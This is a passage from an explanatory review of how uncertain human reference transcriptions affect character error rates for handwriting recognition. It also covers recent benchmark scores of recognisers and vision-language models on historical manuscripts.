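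The four votes are not independent, either. Both recognisers were trained on an earlier version of the same dataset, so they may repeat the habits of the people who made it. If both make the same mistake, they can tie with two people who read the line correctly, or outvote two people who disagree with each other.

The consensus was still useful for training. A recogniser trained on it had a CER of 4.95%, compared with 5.44% for one trained on a transcription picked at random for each line. Training on all the human, automatic and combined versions together lowered the CER to 4.34%, so the researchers did not need to settle each disagreement before using the data.

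They then tried keeping only the training lines that looked reliable. They gave each line an agreement score based on how close its transcriptions were, on average, to the consensus.

| Lines kept for training | Number of lines | CER on the test lines |
|---|---|---|
| All | 19,013 | 4.95% |
| Agreement of at least 90% | 14,384 | 5.53% |
| Agreement of at least 97% | 9,561 | 7.13% |
| Agreement of at least 99% | 5,578 | 8.51% |

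The recogniser became worse as the agreement rule became stricter. Tarride and colleagues conclude that selecting lines by agreement biases the training data, because people agree most often on lines that are short or easy to read, which leaves too few hard ones. That is plausible, but the rule also removed up to 70% of the lines. They did not train a recogniser on an equally small random sample, which would have separated the two effects. The test lines were also ones on which people agreed exactly, so training on easy lines should have prepared the recogniser well for them. The loss of data therefore probably caused much of the decline here.

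### Amateurs scored against archivists

Later papers most readily quote figures from an older experiment, reported in *Comparing human and machine performances in transcribing 18th century handwritten Venetian script* (Ares Oliveira and Kaplan, 2018). Archivists in Venice had spent two years transcribing about 23,000 snippets of eighteenth-century tax records, mainly the names of people and places. Ares Oliveira and Kaplan paid Italian speakers on an online platform to transcribe some of the same snippets and scored their transcriptions against the archivists' versions. At least three people transcribed each snippet.

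The Italian speakers had to pass a short test before starting and answer check questions throughout. Ares Oliveira and Kaplan counted only people who stayed at least 60% accurate and transcribed at least 50 snippets, which left 8,674 of the 11,727 transcriptions.

The average CER was 13.3% when every difference counted. It fell to 12.4% when punctuation was ignored, 11.4% when capitalization was ignored, and 10.5% when both were. About a fifth of the measured difference came from capitals and punctuation, which the amateurs may have read correctly but typed in their own way. The WER was still 35% with both ignored.

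These figures compare amateurs' transcriptions with experts'. Ares Oliveira and Kaplan treated the archivists' transcriptions as correct and did not test how often two archivists would differ. El Jamiy and colleagues describe the two groups accurately but cite the 10.5 to 13.3% as a CER between annotators, alongside work on agreement. *Unlocking the Archives* (2024), a study of language models as transcribers, cites the word error rates of 35 to 43% as evidence of human error. That is closer to what the experiment measured, which was error by amateurs.

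The task was also unusual because each snippet showed a surname with little context, so readers could not use the rest of the sentence to work out a doubtful letter. Ares Oliveira and Kaplan noticed that their best amateur made up for this by knowing Italian names. People reading whole pages would have more context and might have a lower error rate.

The machine's CER in the same experiment was 7 to 8%, a figure now mostly of historical interest. This was lower than the average amateur's, but the comparison was somewhat uneven because the network had trained on more than 20,000 of the archivists' transcriptions and could learn their conventions along with the handwriting. Ignoring capitals and punctuation lowered the network's CER by less than one percentage point and the amateurs' by almost three.

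### How little is known about experts

Few researchers have published comparisons of different experts' transcriptions. *Unlocking the Archives* reports that a search for work on human error in transcribing historical documents found only the Venetian experiment. El Jamiy and colleagues examined six earlier collections of historical Arabic handwriting and found that none included a measure of agreement between transcribers. Apart from the 1940 US census, which was transcribed twice, their own 127 lines make up much of the evidence.

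Projects more often state the accuracy they asked for. El Jamiy and colleagues mention two large collections of historical documents, one of them newspapers, whose makers specified 99.95% accuracy when they commissioned the transcriptions. *Unlocking the Archives* says that professional transcription services guarantee 99% if the handwriting and the image are clear. These contract terms don't show how often two good readers would differ.

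Other studies score people against a reference, as the Venetian one did. For *HHD-Ethiopic* (Belay, Guyon and colleagues, 2023), several annotators transcribed lines from Ethiopian documents of the eighteenth to twentieth centuries, and an expert supervisor checked them. The researchers then scored human readers against the checked text. *Learning based Ge'ez character handwritten recognition* (Yimer, Cristani and colleagues, 2024) reports a human CER of 25.4% on a mixed set of lines and 33.2% on lines from eighteenth-century manuscripts alone. It does not describe the readers' experience, so these very high rates cannot be used as a measure of expert disagreement.

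Yang (2025), in *Between the Lines*, did use specialists. Three of them transcribed 50 pages from the notebooks of Lin Yutang, a Chinese-American author who switched between Chinese and English, often within a line. Their CERs against the reference were 2.1% for the expert on Lin's writings, 3.3% for the palaeographer (a specialist in old handwriting) and 4.1% for the third transcriber. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant. Nearly a third of the human errors fell into one group, mostly cases where a transcriber had regularised Lin's spelling or punctuation. The figures look similar to the Arabic ones, but they call for caution because Yang counts 2,912 errors by the three machines in the study, fewer than half the number that their error rates imply.

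### Hard lines drop out before anyone counts

Most of these projects removed difficult material at some stage, which lowers the disagreement they report. Suppose two people differ on 2% of the characters in ninety clear lines and on 20% in ten damaged lines of the same length. Their disagreement over all hundred lines is 3.8%. If the project discards the damaged lines first, it will report 2%.

El Jamiy and colleagues left out one copy of al-Bīrūnī's treatise because ink stains and writing that showed through from the other side had made text illegible in 57% of its lines. In the copies they kept, only 1% of the lines are tagged as containing something the annotators could not read or identify. Most of the tags for unreadable text are in three manuscripts, and only one of those supplied a page for the agreement test. The researchers also chose the four test pages because they had no tables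 or diagrams. These choices are sensible for building a collection to train software, though similar rules would probably have excluded the Tolsum tablet. They also mean that the 2.6% measures disagreement about fairly legible running text, and there is no matching figure for the stained copy.

In Belfort, the annotators partly determined which lines were transcribed twice. Two people worked on 64% of the pages, yet only 37% of the lines in the dataset have two transcriptions. If the pages were about equally long, only around half of the transcribed lines on the pages with two annotators had a second transcription. Tarride and colleagues explain that at least one person had skipped many of the difficult lines or left them blank. The guide told people to do this when several words were illegible, but also when the software had highlighted several lines at once, so some of the missing lines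 may have been readable. A line that only one person transcribed cannot add to the measured disagreement, even when the other person gave up because it was hard to read.

The choice of test lines affects machine scores too. The Belfort team first built its test set only from lines on which two people agreed exactly, to make the reference reliable. A recogniser trained on all the human transcriptions of the remaining lines had a CER of 5.57% on that set. When the researchers instead divided the lines at random, keeping the sets the same size, the CER was 10.54%.

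The recogniser's error rates also suggested that the agreed lines were unusually easy. A recogniser normally does best on the lines it trained on, but this one had a CER of 8.74% on its training lines and a lower CER on the unseen test lines. Tarride and colleagues do not treat the 10.54% CER on the random test set as the true rate, because that set contains human mistakes as well as harder handwriting. They conclude that they cannot determine the recogniser's accuracy precisely from either set.

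Software can also do the discarding. *Reading the Registers of Honorius III without Manual Line Transcription* (2026) describes a system for thirteenth-century papal registers that uses an existing edition as its reference. A program matches each line the recogniser read with a passage of the edition, and rejects the match if the two texts differ too much. It accepted 79.3% of the 2,004 test lines. The main error rate covers only accepted lines of at least 15 characters, so it may leave out some of the recogniser's worst readings.

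On one page, the character error rate (CER) was 6.8% for the accepted text and 17.4% for everything the recogniser read. The larger figure also counts marginal notes, headings and lines in the wrong order, so not all of the gap comes from hard handwriting. The study reports both rates and the share of lines accepted, so readers can still see how much the acceptance rule removed.

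## What an uncertain reference does to an error rate

A CER measures how far the machine's text is from the reference, but a historian wants to know how far it is from what the scribe wrote. The two figures can differ only so much. One way to turn the machine's text into the true text is to turn it into the reference first and then correct the reference's mistakes, so the shortest route never needs more changes than those two steps together. Mathematicians call this the triangle inequality. If *M* is the machine's text, *R* the reference and *T* the true text, and all three are about equally long, then

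$$|\mathrm{CER}(M,R) - \mathrm{CER}(R,T)| \;\le\; \mathrm{CER}(M,T) \;\le\; \mathrm{CER}(M,R) + \mathrm{CER}(R,T)$$

Suppose a model has a measured CER of 1.67% and 1% of the reference's characters are wrong. The model's true error rate could be anything from 0.67% to 2.67%. In a text of 10,000 characters, the model differs from the reference in 167 places and the reference has 100 mistakes. If the model transcribed all 100 of those characters correctly, only 67 of the differences are its errors. If it made the same 100 mistakes, they don't count as differences, and it has 267 errors in total.

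The rule also applies to two people. The annotators of the Arabic treatise differed by 2.6%, so their error rates must add up to at least 2.6%, and they cannot both be below 1.3%. One of them may have made no errors. Their disagreement doesn't set a maximum, because both error rates may be much higher than 1.3% if the annotators often made the same mistakes.

All this assumes that a true text exists. Su (2024) assumes this in *On truthing issues in supervised classification*, so if two people label the same item differently, at least one must be wrong. Plank (2022), in *The “Problem” of Human Label Variation*, objects that projects assume a single correct answer when they treat all disagreement as noise. Su's assumption holds for disputes about what the scribe wrote but not for disputes about conventions, so the bounds apply only once a project has fixed its rules. The true text is then whatever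 a faultless reader would type under those rules.

### Independent and shared mistakes

A perfect reader would not get a CER of zero. It would differ from the reference wherever the reference is wrong, and so would score 1% in this example. More generally, suppose a model repeats a share *s* of the reference's mistakes and reads the rest of those characters correctly. Then

$$\mathrm{CER}(M,R) = \mathrm{CER}(M,T) + (1-2s)\,\mathrm{CER}(R,T)$$

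For a measured CER of 1.67% and a reference error of 1%, the true rate depends on *s* as follows:

| Share of the reference's mistakes that the model repeats | True CER |
|---|---|
| None | 0.67% |
| A quarter | 1.17% |
| Half | 1.67% |
| Three quarters | 2.17% |
| All | 2.67% |

If the model's mistakes are independent of the reference's, the model will be wrong at about one of those 100 places, and its true CER is about 0.68%. The measured CER is then more than twice the true one.

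Independence is often a poor assumption. People and software both struggle with faint letters, and a recogniser may repeat its transcribers' habits, as the two in Belfort may have done. Grieggs, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Human Perception to Improve Handwritten Document Transcription*, note that experts transcribing medieval Latin often expand abbreviations and correct the spelling, which makes their texts unsuitable as diplomatic references. A model that makes the same silent corrections will match such a reference better than one that transcribes what is on the page. Lam and Stork (2003), in *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, derived upper and lower bounds on the true error rate when the labeller and the software are not independent.

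Errors in the reference can make a worse model outrank a better one. Suppose a reference of 10,000 characters contains 100 errors. A model that reads every character correctly differs from the reference in 100 places, so its CER is 1%. A second model makes 50 mistakes of its own and repeats 80 of the reference's errors, so 130 of its characters are wrong. It differs from the reference in only 70 places, which are its own 50 mistakes and the 20 characters it read correctly where the reference is wrong, so its CER is 0.7%.

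If two models repeat the same share of the reference's mistakes, those mistakes distort both scores equally and the gap between the scores is correct. *BigO(Bench)* (2025), a test of AI-written code, points out that a wrong label is wrong for every model. It calculates that treating label errors as independent for each model overstates the uncertainty about the gap between two models by a factor of 1.8 to 3. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimates that on average at least 3.3% of the labels in ten popular test sets were wrong, yet correcting them left the models' relative rankings unchanged.

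Rankings are less reliable when the models have similar scores but are of different types. Suppose the reference has an error rate of 1%, and one model repeats 50% of its mistakes while another repeats 20%. The gap between the models' scores then shifts by 0.6 percentage points, which is more than the gap between Qwen and TrOCR in the test by Vesalainen and colleagues.

### Faulty references in the Bullinger letters

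Some mistakes in references come from software, not from the transcribers. Jungo, Vögtlin and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Ground Truth Quality on Handwriting Recognition*, studied about 155,000 lines from letters written or received by Heinrich Bullinger, a sixteenth-century Swiss reformer. Scholars had transcribed whole pages, and a program then matched each piece of text to the image of a single line. When a word was split between two lines, the program usually put the whole word at the end of the first line and none of it on the next. A recogniser that read both lines correctly was therefore marked wrong twice, once for leaving the second half of the word off the first line and once for including it on the next.

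The reference also expands abbreviations. In one line, the writer shortened a name that the reference gives in full as *Froschouerus*. The recogniser produced *Froscu*, and the scorer counted every missing letter as an error.

Jungo and colleagues looked for suspicious lines in two ways. They compared the recogniser's reading with the reference, looking for at least three extra or missing characters at the end of one line or the start of the next. They also trained a model on Finnish court records to recognise split words. Annotators then checked 1,900 lines, concentrating on these suspected faults, and corrected 1,463 (77%) of them. The proportion needing correction in the whole collection is presumably much lower.

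They scored two recognisers before and after the corrections, leaving out 22 lines that the annotators could not settle.

| Test lines | Reference | PyLaia CER | TrOCR CER |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 31,103 | Original | 9.13% | 10.74% |
| 1,878 checked lines | Original | 19.47% | 18.56% |
| The same 1,878 lines | Corrected | 12.89% | 14.54% |

Correcting the reference removed a third of PyLaia's apparent errors on the checked lines, although the model's output had not changed. By the triangle inequality, the original reference for these lines must have had an error rate of at least about 6.6%. With the correction, TrOCR went from leading PyLaia by almost one percentage point to trailing it by more than one and a half.

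The likely reason for the reversal is that TrOCR writes its output with a language model, and Jungo and colleagues observe that such systems tend to complete words whenever they can, as the faulty reference did. When they trained both systems without the suspicious lines, TrOCR lost its lead on the original reference, as this explanation would predict. But PyLaia's score against the faulty reference also improved by about a point, which the explanation does not predict, so the cause of the reversal is not settled.

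Removing suspicious lines from the training data raised PyLaia's CER on the corrected lines from 12.89% to 13.12%. Stricter selection also made the recogniser worse in the Belfort experiment. Jungo and colleagues also compared the filtered lines with training sets of the same size, which the Belfort team did not do. The filtered lines gave better results in that comparison, so the harm came from having fewer lines.

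The Switchboard test, a collection of telephone conversations long used to score speech recognition, had a similar problem. *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (2022) corrected the test's reference transcripts and traced the vast majority of the changes to a script that had converted the files between formats.

### Is human agreement a ceiling?

Researchers often say that a machine cannot agree with people more than people agree with each other. *Rule Writing or Annotation*, a study of software for marking noun phrases, makes a typical version of this claim. It scored its annotators against a standard collection and called the result an effective upper bound for any system trained on their work.

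The arithmetic above refutes the general claim. If two people each misread 1.3% of the characters and their mistakes are independent, they differ on about 2.6%, while a perfect machine would differ from each by only 1.3%.

In *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) tested whether software trained on fallible people's labels can agree with those people more than they agree with each other. They simulated two annotators who sorted items into two classes, each with some randomness. Each annotator labelled half of 1,000 training items, and both labelled the same 100 test items. Agreement was measured with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. The annotators' average agreement with each other was 0.58, while a simple model trained on their labels agreed with them at 0.67. The model had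 learned the pattern the annotators shared and always gave the likelier answer, whereas they sometimes gave the other by chance.

Richie and colleagues then varied how consistent the annotators were, how much they differed in strictness, whether the model also answered with some randomness, and whether it lacked information that the annotators used. The model agreed with the annotators better than they agreed with each other in 46 of the 54 combinations, and it lacked information in all eight exceptions. Missing information matters for manuscripts because a papyrologist can tilt the tablet or consult another copy, while the software may have only one photograph. These were simulations of a simple choice, but Richie and colleagues also report that 20 real systems, described in six papers, had already exceeded the agreement between their annotators.

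Human readings can even reveal that a machine is more accurate than the humans. *Humanly certifying superhuman classifiers* sets out a theory for estimating accuracy against a truth that nobody has observed, using only imperfect human labels. A simple version works for transcriptions. If mistakes are rare and independent, the CER between two readers is roughly the sum of their error rates, so three comparisons determine all three rates. For annotators *A* and *B* and a machine *M*:

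$$\mathrm{CER}(M,T) \approx \frac{\mathrm{CER}(M,A) + \mathrm{CER}(M,B) - \mathrm{CER}(A,B)}{2}$$

Suppose the annotators differ by 2.6%, and the machine differs from one by 1.7% and from the other by 1.9%. The machine's error rate is then about 0.5%, and the annotators' are 1.2% and 1.4%. *Algebraic Evaluation Theorems* (2024) proves a related result for yes-or-no decisions, that three judges with independent errors are enough to estimate each judge's accuracy, leaving two possible solutions.

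The estimate's accuracy depends on the assumption that the machine and the annotators make errors independently. If the machine learned from annotator *A*'s transcriptions and copies *A*'s mistakes, the estimate will overstate the machine's accuracy. If *A* and *B* relied on the same faulty edition and the machine read the page correctly, the estimate will understate it.

Uncertain references limit how well a test can distinguish a good reader from a bad one. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain why in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*. If experts are evenly split between two answers, someone who picks one by coin toss will match the reference as often as another expert would. They checked this on 500 chest X-rays, using the majority view of five radiologists as the reference. Three other radiologists averaged 95% accuracy where all five agreed and 63% where the five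 split three to two. At finding medical devices such as tubes, these three radiologists scored an F1 of 0.98 on the unanimous cases, more than 22 points above two leading AI models. On the split cases, they scored 0.72 and the models about 0.76.

A study of skin conditions also shows that uncertain labels make a difference in skill harder to see, though they need not hide it. *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (Rikhye et al., 2024) reports how often dermatologists and an AI included the correct condition in their top three suggestions. In the first dataset, dermatologists led the AI by 92% to 82% when a panel of three agreed, and the two were about level when the panel disagreed completely. In the second dataset, the dermatologists' lead shrank from 23 points to 11.

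Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting scores separately by how much the experts agreed. For transcriptions, that would mean one CER for the text that all transcribers read alike and another for the disputed places. The coin toss overstates the problem in handwriting, since a reader must know that a shape could be *e* or *a* before guessing between them. But a machine that only guesses between plausible letters can still score about as well as an expert on the disputed characters. The agreed text is also a limited test, because it tends to be easy.

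### Scoring against several transcriptions

One remedy is to keep all the human transcriptions and credit the machine for matching any of them. McNamara, del Río Fernández and colleagues (2024) tried this on speech recognition in *Style-agnostic evaluation of ASR using multiple reference transcripts*, using 16 hours of podcasts. They had one transcript that kept every stutter and filler word and one that a transcriber had lightly edited. Their program aligns the two and, wherever they differ, scores the machine's output against the closer version.

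In an experiment by the transcription company Rev, OpenAI's speech system had a WER of 11.2% against the verbatim transcript and 9.6% against the edited one, but 5.5% against the two combined. Using rules to remove filler words, repetitions and similar differences had lowered the first figure only to 9.2%. Rev also tested its own system in two settings, and each beat the other by more than four percentage points on the transcript that matched its style. Against the combined reference, their WERs were 5.4% and 5.2%.

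Best-match scoring treats every human reading as acceptable. That is reasonable for *super* and ſuꝑ, but in the Belfort line about the law it would accept both *an 9* and *au 9*, although the scribe wrote only one of them. It can also accept combinations that nobody typed. If each word's variants are matched separately, *des 7 Brumaire au 9* counts as perfect. McNamara and colleagues reduce this problem by keeping neighbouring differences together, which would exclude *Brumaire au* but still allow *des 7 Brumaire an 9*. Adding a reference can lower the best-match error rate but never raise it, so scores based on two transcriptions are not comparable with scores based on five.

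A transcriber can avoid some of this by specifying which alternatives count as correct. *asr_eval* (2026), a set of tools for scoring speech recognition, uses the notation {one|1} to mean that either form is correct. A manuscript transcriber could likewise write {iulia|Iuliae} and still allow only one reading of a numeral.

If the alternatives serve different purposes, separate scores are more informative than a combined one. Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki (2026), in *What Counts as an Error?*, scored 11 systems on recordings of people who stutter, once against the words as spoken and once against the sentence the speaker intended. The system that did best against the spoken words came fifth against the intended sentences. Systems that choose each word partly from the words before it did better on intended sentences, while systems that rely more on the sound at each moment did better on verbatim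 ones. TrOCR and PyLaia differ in the same way, which makes it more plausible that TrOCR leads on the faulty Bullinger reference because it completes words.

Averaging the CERs against each transcription is stricter than taking the best match, but it cannot show which annotator was right. If two annotators differ by 2.6%, no text can have an average CER below 1.3%, by the triangle inequality. A model that copies the first annotator's transcription, mistakes included, gets exactly 1.3%. So does a perfect model, if the true reading always matches at least one of the two transcriptions.

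Researchers can also score each expert against the other experts, and the machine against the same experts. This shows whether the machine disagrees with experts more than they disagree among themselves, rather than how accurate it is. For medicine, *Evaluation of artificial intelligence on a reference standard based on subjective interpretation* recommends that researchers who lack a proper reference standard report agreement and drop claims of accuracy.

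Machine and human agreement can be compared fairly only when both are measured against the same kind of reference. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people and an automatic judge rated 168 images. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, pairs of people averaged 0.53. The judge scored 0.73 against the majority of the four, but almost anyone would agree more with a majority than with one person, because a majority is steadier. Against individuals, the judge scored between 0.53 and 0.58, about the same as the people.

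This method also needs several readings of every item. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) started with 716 cases that three dermatologists had seen. All three considered the images usable in 318, and the researchers could recover each doctor's separate diagnoses in only 78. Those 78 were more contested than the rest, so using only them made the test harder, whereas selection in the transcription projects usually made the test easier.

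### Combining several readings into one

A majority vote works very well if readers make independent mistakes. If three readers each misread 2% of the letters, at least two of them will misread the same letter only 0.12% of the time. But voting raises the error rate on letters that most readers misread. If each of the three has a 60% chance of making the same misreading, the majority will be wrong 65% of the time.

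A vote also counts a careless reader as much as a careful one. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates each person's reliability without an answer key. Applied to letters, it works like this:

1. Take the majority reading of each letter as a provisional truth.
2. For each reader, count how often they wrote each letter when the provisional truth was, say, *a*. This produces a table of the reader's typical confusions.
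3. Use the tables to recalculate how probable each possible reading is.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the answers stop changing.

In the third step, the probability that the true letter is *k* is proportional to

$$p_k \prod_{r} \theta_r(k, x_r)$$

where *p<sub>k</sub>* is how common the letter is and *θ<sub>r</sub>(k, x<sub>r</sub>)* is the probability that reader *r* writes *x<sub>r</sub>* when the letter is *k*. Suppose two readers see an *e* and a third sees an *a*. The first two correctly write *e* for 95% of true *e*s, but they also write it for 30% of true *a*s. The third correctly writes *a* 98% of the time and mistakes an *e* for an *a* only 2% of the time. If both letters are equally common, the probability of *a* is 83%, although two of the three readers chose *e*.

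Using a statistical algorithm to infer a consensus can bring little gain over a plain majority vote. In *Concordance in basal cell carcinoma diagnosis* (2024), one of four dermatologists disagreed with the other three about twice as much as they disagreed among themselves, yet the two methods gave nearly the same result for 200 of 204 images.

The basic method assumes that a reader is equally likely to misread every example of a letter, whether it is clear or almost rubbed away. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026), which uses Dawid and Skene's tables to simulate dermatologists, calls the same assumption a deliberate simplification. *STABLEVAL* (2026) instead estimates both how ambiguous each item is and how each annotator behaves.

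Shared mistakes are a more serious problem. If two readers often make the same error, the method takes their agreement as a sign of reliability and lowers its estimate of the third reader's reliability, even though the third reader was right. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) proves that for pairs of AI models judging true and false statements, agreement alone cannot separate many shared errors from correct answers. Without an answer key, the researchers could confirm a shared error only when both models accepted two statements that could not both be true.

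Adjudication brings in another expert to settle the differences. It should remove most slips, because the adjudicator can check both readings against the page. Elangovan and colleagues argue, though, that an adjudicator's decision is one more opinion, and a different adjudicator might decide otherwise. If two transcribers differ on 260 of 10,000 characters and the adjudicator is right about 90% of them, the reference still has 26 errors. It also keeps every mistake that both transcribers made identically, because the adjudicator reviews only the differences.

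Showing the adjudicator a machine's reading might expose some of those mistakes, but it would also make the reference less independent of the machine. The people who corrected the Switchboard transcripts could consult four human transcription services but no speech recognition system.

### Leaving a reading undecided

All these ways of combining readings produce one answer for every letter, even if the page does not contain enough evidence for one. A project can instead let transcribers mark a letter as undecidable and leave it out of the score. This assumes that they use the mark consistently, and Youtie's experience with dots suggests that they may not. Leaving out hard letters also lowers the error rate. If a model has 167 differences in 10,000 characters, and 80 of them fall among 200 characters that the editors consider undecidable, excluding those characters lowers its CER from 1.67%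 to 0.89%. The number of excluded characters therefore belongs next to the score.

*Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) keeps uncertain cases in the evaluation. It distinguishes annotation uncertainty, which more or better-trained experts could reduce, from inherent uncertainty, which remains because the image does not contain enough information. The test task was to identify 419 skin conditions from photographs. Several dermatologists had each given a ranked list of possible diagnoses for each photograph. In one case, six dermatologists were mainly split between a hemangioma, a benign growth of blood vessels, and a melanoma, a dangerous cancer.

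The researchers used a statistical model to turn the lists into 1,000 plausible versions of the truth for each case, rather than choosing one diagnosis. They scored each AI system against every version and averaged the scores. For the disputed growth, one system's three suggestions included the leading diagnosis in 70% of the versions, and another's included it in all of them.

At least a quarter of the cases were significantly uncertain. A system's overall accuracy could vary by up to four percentage points depending on which reference answers the scorer used, and the conventional single answer typically overstated the systems' performance. Requiring systems to match the whole set of likely conditions, not just the first, also changed their ranking.

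Stutz and colleagues' results depend on how much they trust the dermatologists. They could not determine the right level of trust, so they reported results for a range of levels. They also assumed that the dermatologists' errors were independent, and acknowledge that their model cannot reliably separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

The same approach could work for transcriptions. Suppose two experts differ on 260 of 10,000 characters. The machine agrees with the first expert on 150 of these, with the second on 90 and with neither on 20. It also differs from the text they agree on in 60 places. If a coin toss decides each dispute, the machine's CER averages 2% and is rarely more than 0.2 percentage points higher or lower. This range is too narrow if one expert was consistently right about a particular letter, because disputes over that letter should then all be decided the same way. The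 CER is 1.7% if the first expert was always right and 2.3% if the second was. If any combination of their readings is allowed, it can be anywhere from 0.8% to 3.2%.

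## How current models score against expert transcriptions

Vision-language models now transcribe ordinary English documents of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries with a CER below 2%. The lowest CER in a current test on medieval German is almost 9%, and a recent Google model had a CER of 16% to 22% on medieval Arabic. The historian who ran the English test describes the result as expert-level, although no palaeographers took part in the test.

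### Medieval German from Basel

The newest scores come from RISE, a group at the University of Basel that maintains the tests in Hindermann, Marti and colleagues' *RISE Humanities Data Benchmark* (2026). One test, *Medieval Manuscripts*, uses 12 pages from a small parchment book in which Hans Rot and his son Peter described their pilgrimages to the Holy Land in 1440 and 1453. Ina Serif, a specialist, made a diplomatic transcription as the reference. The models must also transcribe diplomatically, and return the main text, the leaf number and each marginal note separately.

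By 20 November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest CER, at 8.8%. The median over 118 tests was 29.6%. RISE ranks 29 models as joint first because the differences between them are within sampling error. They include OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, but also Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that costs less than a dollar per 1,000 pages. Twelve pages are probably too few to show whether the small model reads as well as the large ones. RISE ranks each model by its best run, which favours models with more than one run. It has not yet run Claude Fable 5.2 on these pages.

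RISE calculates a CER for each part of a page, caps it at 100%, and averages the parts regardless of length, so the 8.8% is not the share of characters that the models misread. Suppose a model misreads 50 of the 500 characters in the main text. The page scores 5% if the model gets the two-digit leaf number right and 55% if it misses the number. Counting all the characters together would give about 10% in both cases. Marginal notes also carry a lot of weight in the average, and models read them much less accurately than the main text. The median CER per page is 19% for main text and 37% for the first marginal note.

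The measure may also affect the ranking. RISE previously ranked models by a similarity score that depends on capitals and line breaks, which its CER ignores. GLM-5.3-Flash came third on the similarity score but is outside the top 29 on CER. The change of measure may not be the only cause, because RISE also began counting unreadable answers as complete failures between the two rankings.

Serif's reference has needed corrections too. RISE fixed typing errors in two pages in October 2025 and added a missing leaf number, 69, a year later. Until then, a model that read the number correctly lost marks for it. RISE has no human score for these pages, so nobody knows how far a second specialist would differ from Serif. The best models score about 98 out of 100 on RISE's personnel cards from 1941 to 1961, but those cards are partly typed and scored differently.

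Specialised recognisers reach similar error rates on medieval writing after training on comparable material. Sharma, Flammini and Simonetta (2026), in *TrOCR for Medieval HTR*, trained TrOCR further on a thirteenth-century Italian manuscript and reached a CER of 8.0%. Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Democratizing the medieval English legal tradition*, cite a CER of 9% to 11% for a version of TrOCR trained on manuscripts from the twelfth to sixteenth centuries. They also cite a recent comparison which found that ready-made recognisers were still far from a general solution. These figures come from different manuscripts and scoring rules, so they don't show which kind of system reads medieval writing better. Unlike the trained versions of TrOCR, the general models in the Basel test needed no training pages.

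### Tests by the makers of Transkribus

In June 2026 Transkribus, a widely used platform for specialised recognisers, released Text Titan II, a single model for print and handwriting in the Latin alphabet. According to *Introducing Text Titan II* (Prokop, 2026), the model's CER is about 47% lower on average than Text Titan I's. The test set was 2,016 pages chosen to represent what people bring to the platform. Of these, 81% were handwritten and about a third were in German. Staff checked the reference transcriptions by hand.

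A relative improvement does not show how much correction a page still needs. A 47% reduction could take a CER from 20% to 10.6%, or from 4% to 2.1%. Transkribus published absolute figures for an intermediate version in *New Text Titan I ter*. That version had a CER of 10.8% on handwriting, compared with 35.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best general model in the test.

Part of that gap may come from refusals, because general models sometimes refused to transcribe a difficult page and Transkribus counted each refusal as a CER of 100%. If a model refused one page in four and had a CER of 13.3% on the others, its average would be 35%. A refusal is a failure for an archive, but it is easy to notice, whereas a page with many small errors may look finished. Gemini 2.5 Flash is also several generations old. RISE's ranking includes no Transkribus model, so it can't be used to compare newer general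 models with Transkribus.

Scores on websites that collect other people's results need particular care. CodeSOTA's *Handwriting OCR* used to list precise error rates for GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 on a well-known set of handwritten English lines. CodeSOTA has withdrawn them because the cited references contained no such tests.

### Fifty English documents

In November 2025 the historians Mark Humphries and Lianne Leddy tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 50 handwritten documents in English, totaling about 10,000 words. Humphries described the results in *Gemini 3 Solves Handwriting Recognition and it’s a Bitter Lesson*, published in his newsletter, Generative History. The documents come from eighteenth- and nineteenth-century Britain and North America and include letters, legal papers, minutes and journals. Humphries and Leddy chose them to represent the material they usually work with.

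Humphries and Leddy instructed the model to keep the original spelling, capitals and punctuation, and to insert additions where the writer had marked them. They ran every document ten times. They set the model to vary its answers as little as possible and minimized its "thinking", the working text a model can produce before it answers. More thinking made transcription worse, and Humphries found the same with models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Before scoring, they removed extra spaces and special formatting and made the quotation marks uniform.

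Gemini 3 Pro had a strict CER of 1.67% and a WER of 4.42%. Humphries and Leddy have since tested newer models on the same documents, and Humphries reported the results in replies to readers of Generative History.

| Model | Strict CER | Strict WER | Modified CER | Modified WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.67% | 4.42% | 0.69% | 1.33% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.30% | 5.59% | 0.85% | 1.91% |
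| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.99% | 6.92% | 1.28% | 2.58% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.28% | 9.03% | 2.53% | 4.38% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 10.45% | 15.65% | 7.47% | 9.88% |

The documents average 200 words, so Gemini 3 Pro got about nine words wrong in each by the strict count and fewer than three by the modified count. OpenAI's model at the time had a strict CER of 16.8%.

The modified score excludes errors in capitals and punctuation, inconsistencies of format, ambiguous text and text that Humphries considered truly illegible. He calls these "pseudo-errors" because most of them do not change a word's spelling. Excluding a comma read as a full stop is reasonable, but a good palaeographer might do better than the machine on ambiguous and illegible passages. Leaving those passages out lowers the error rate, just as discarding damaged lines before a test would. The strict score is therefore better for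 comparison with other studies, although it counts some differences that don't matter to historians.

Humphries doesn't say who made the reference transcriptions or whether a second person checked them. The strict CER is so low that an error rate of even 1% in the reference would matter a great deal.

### What "expert" means in the English test

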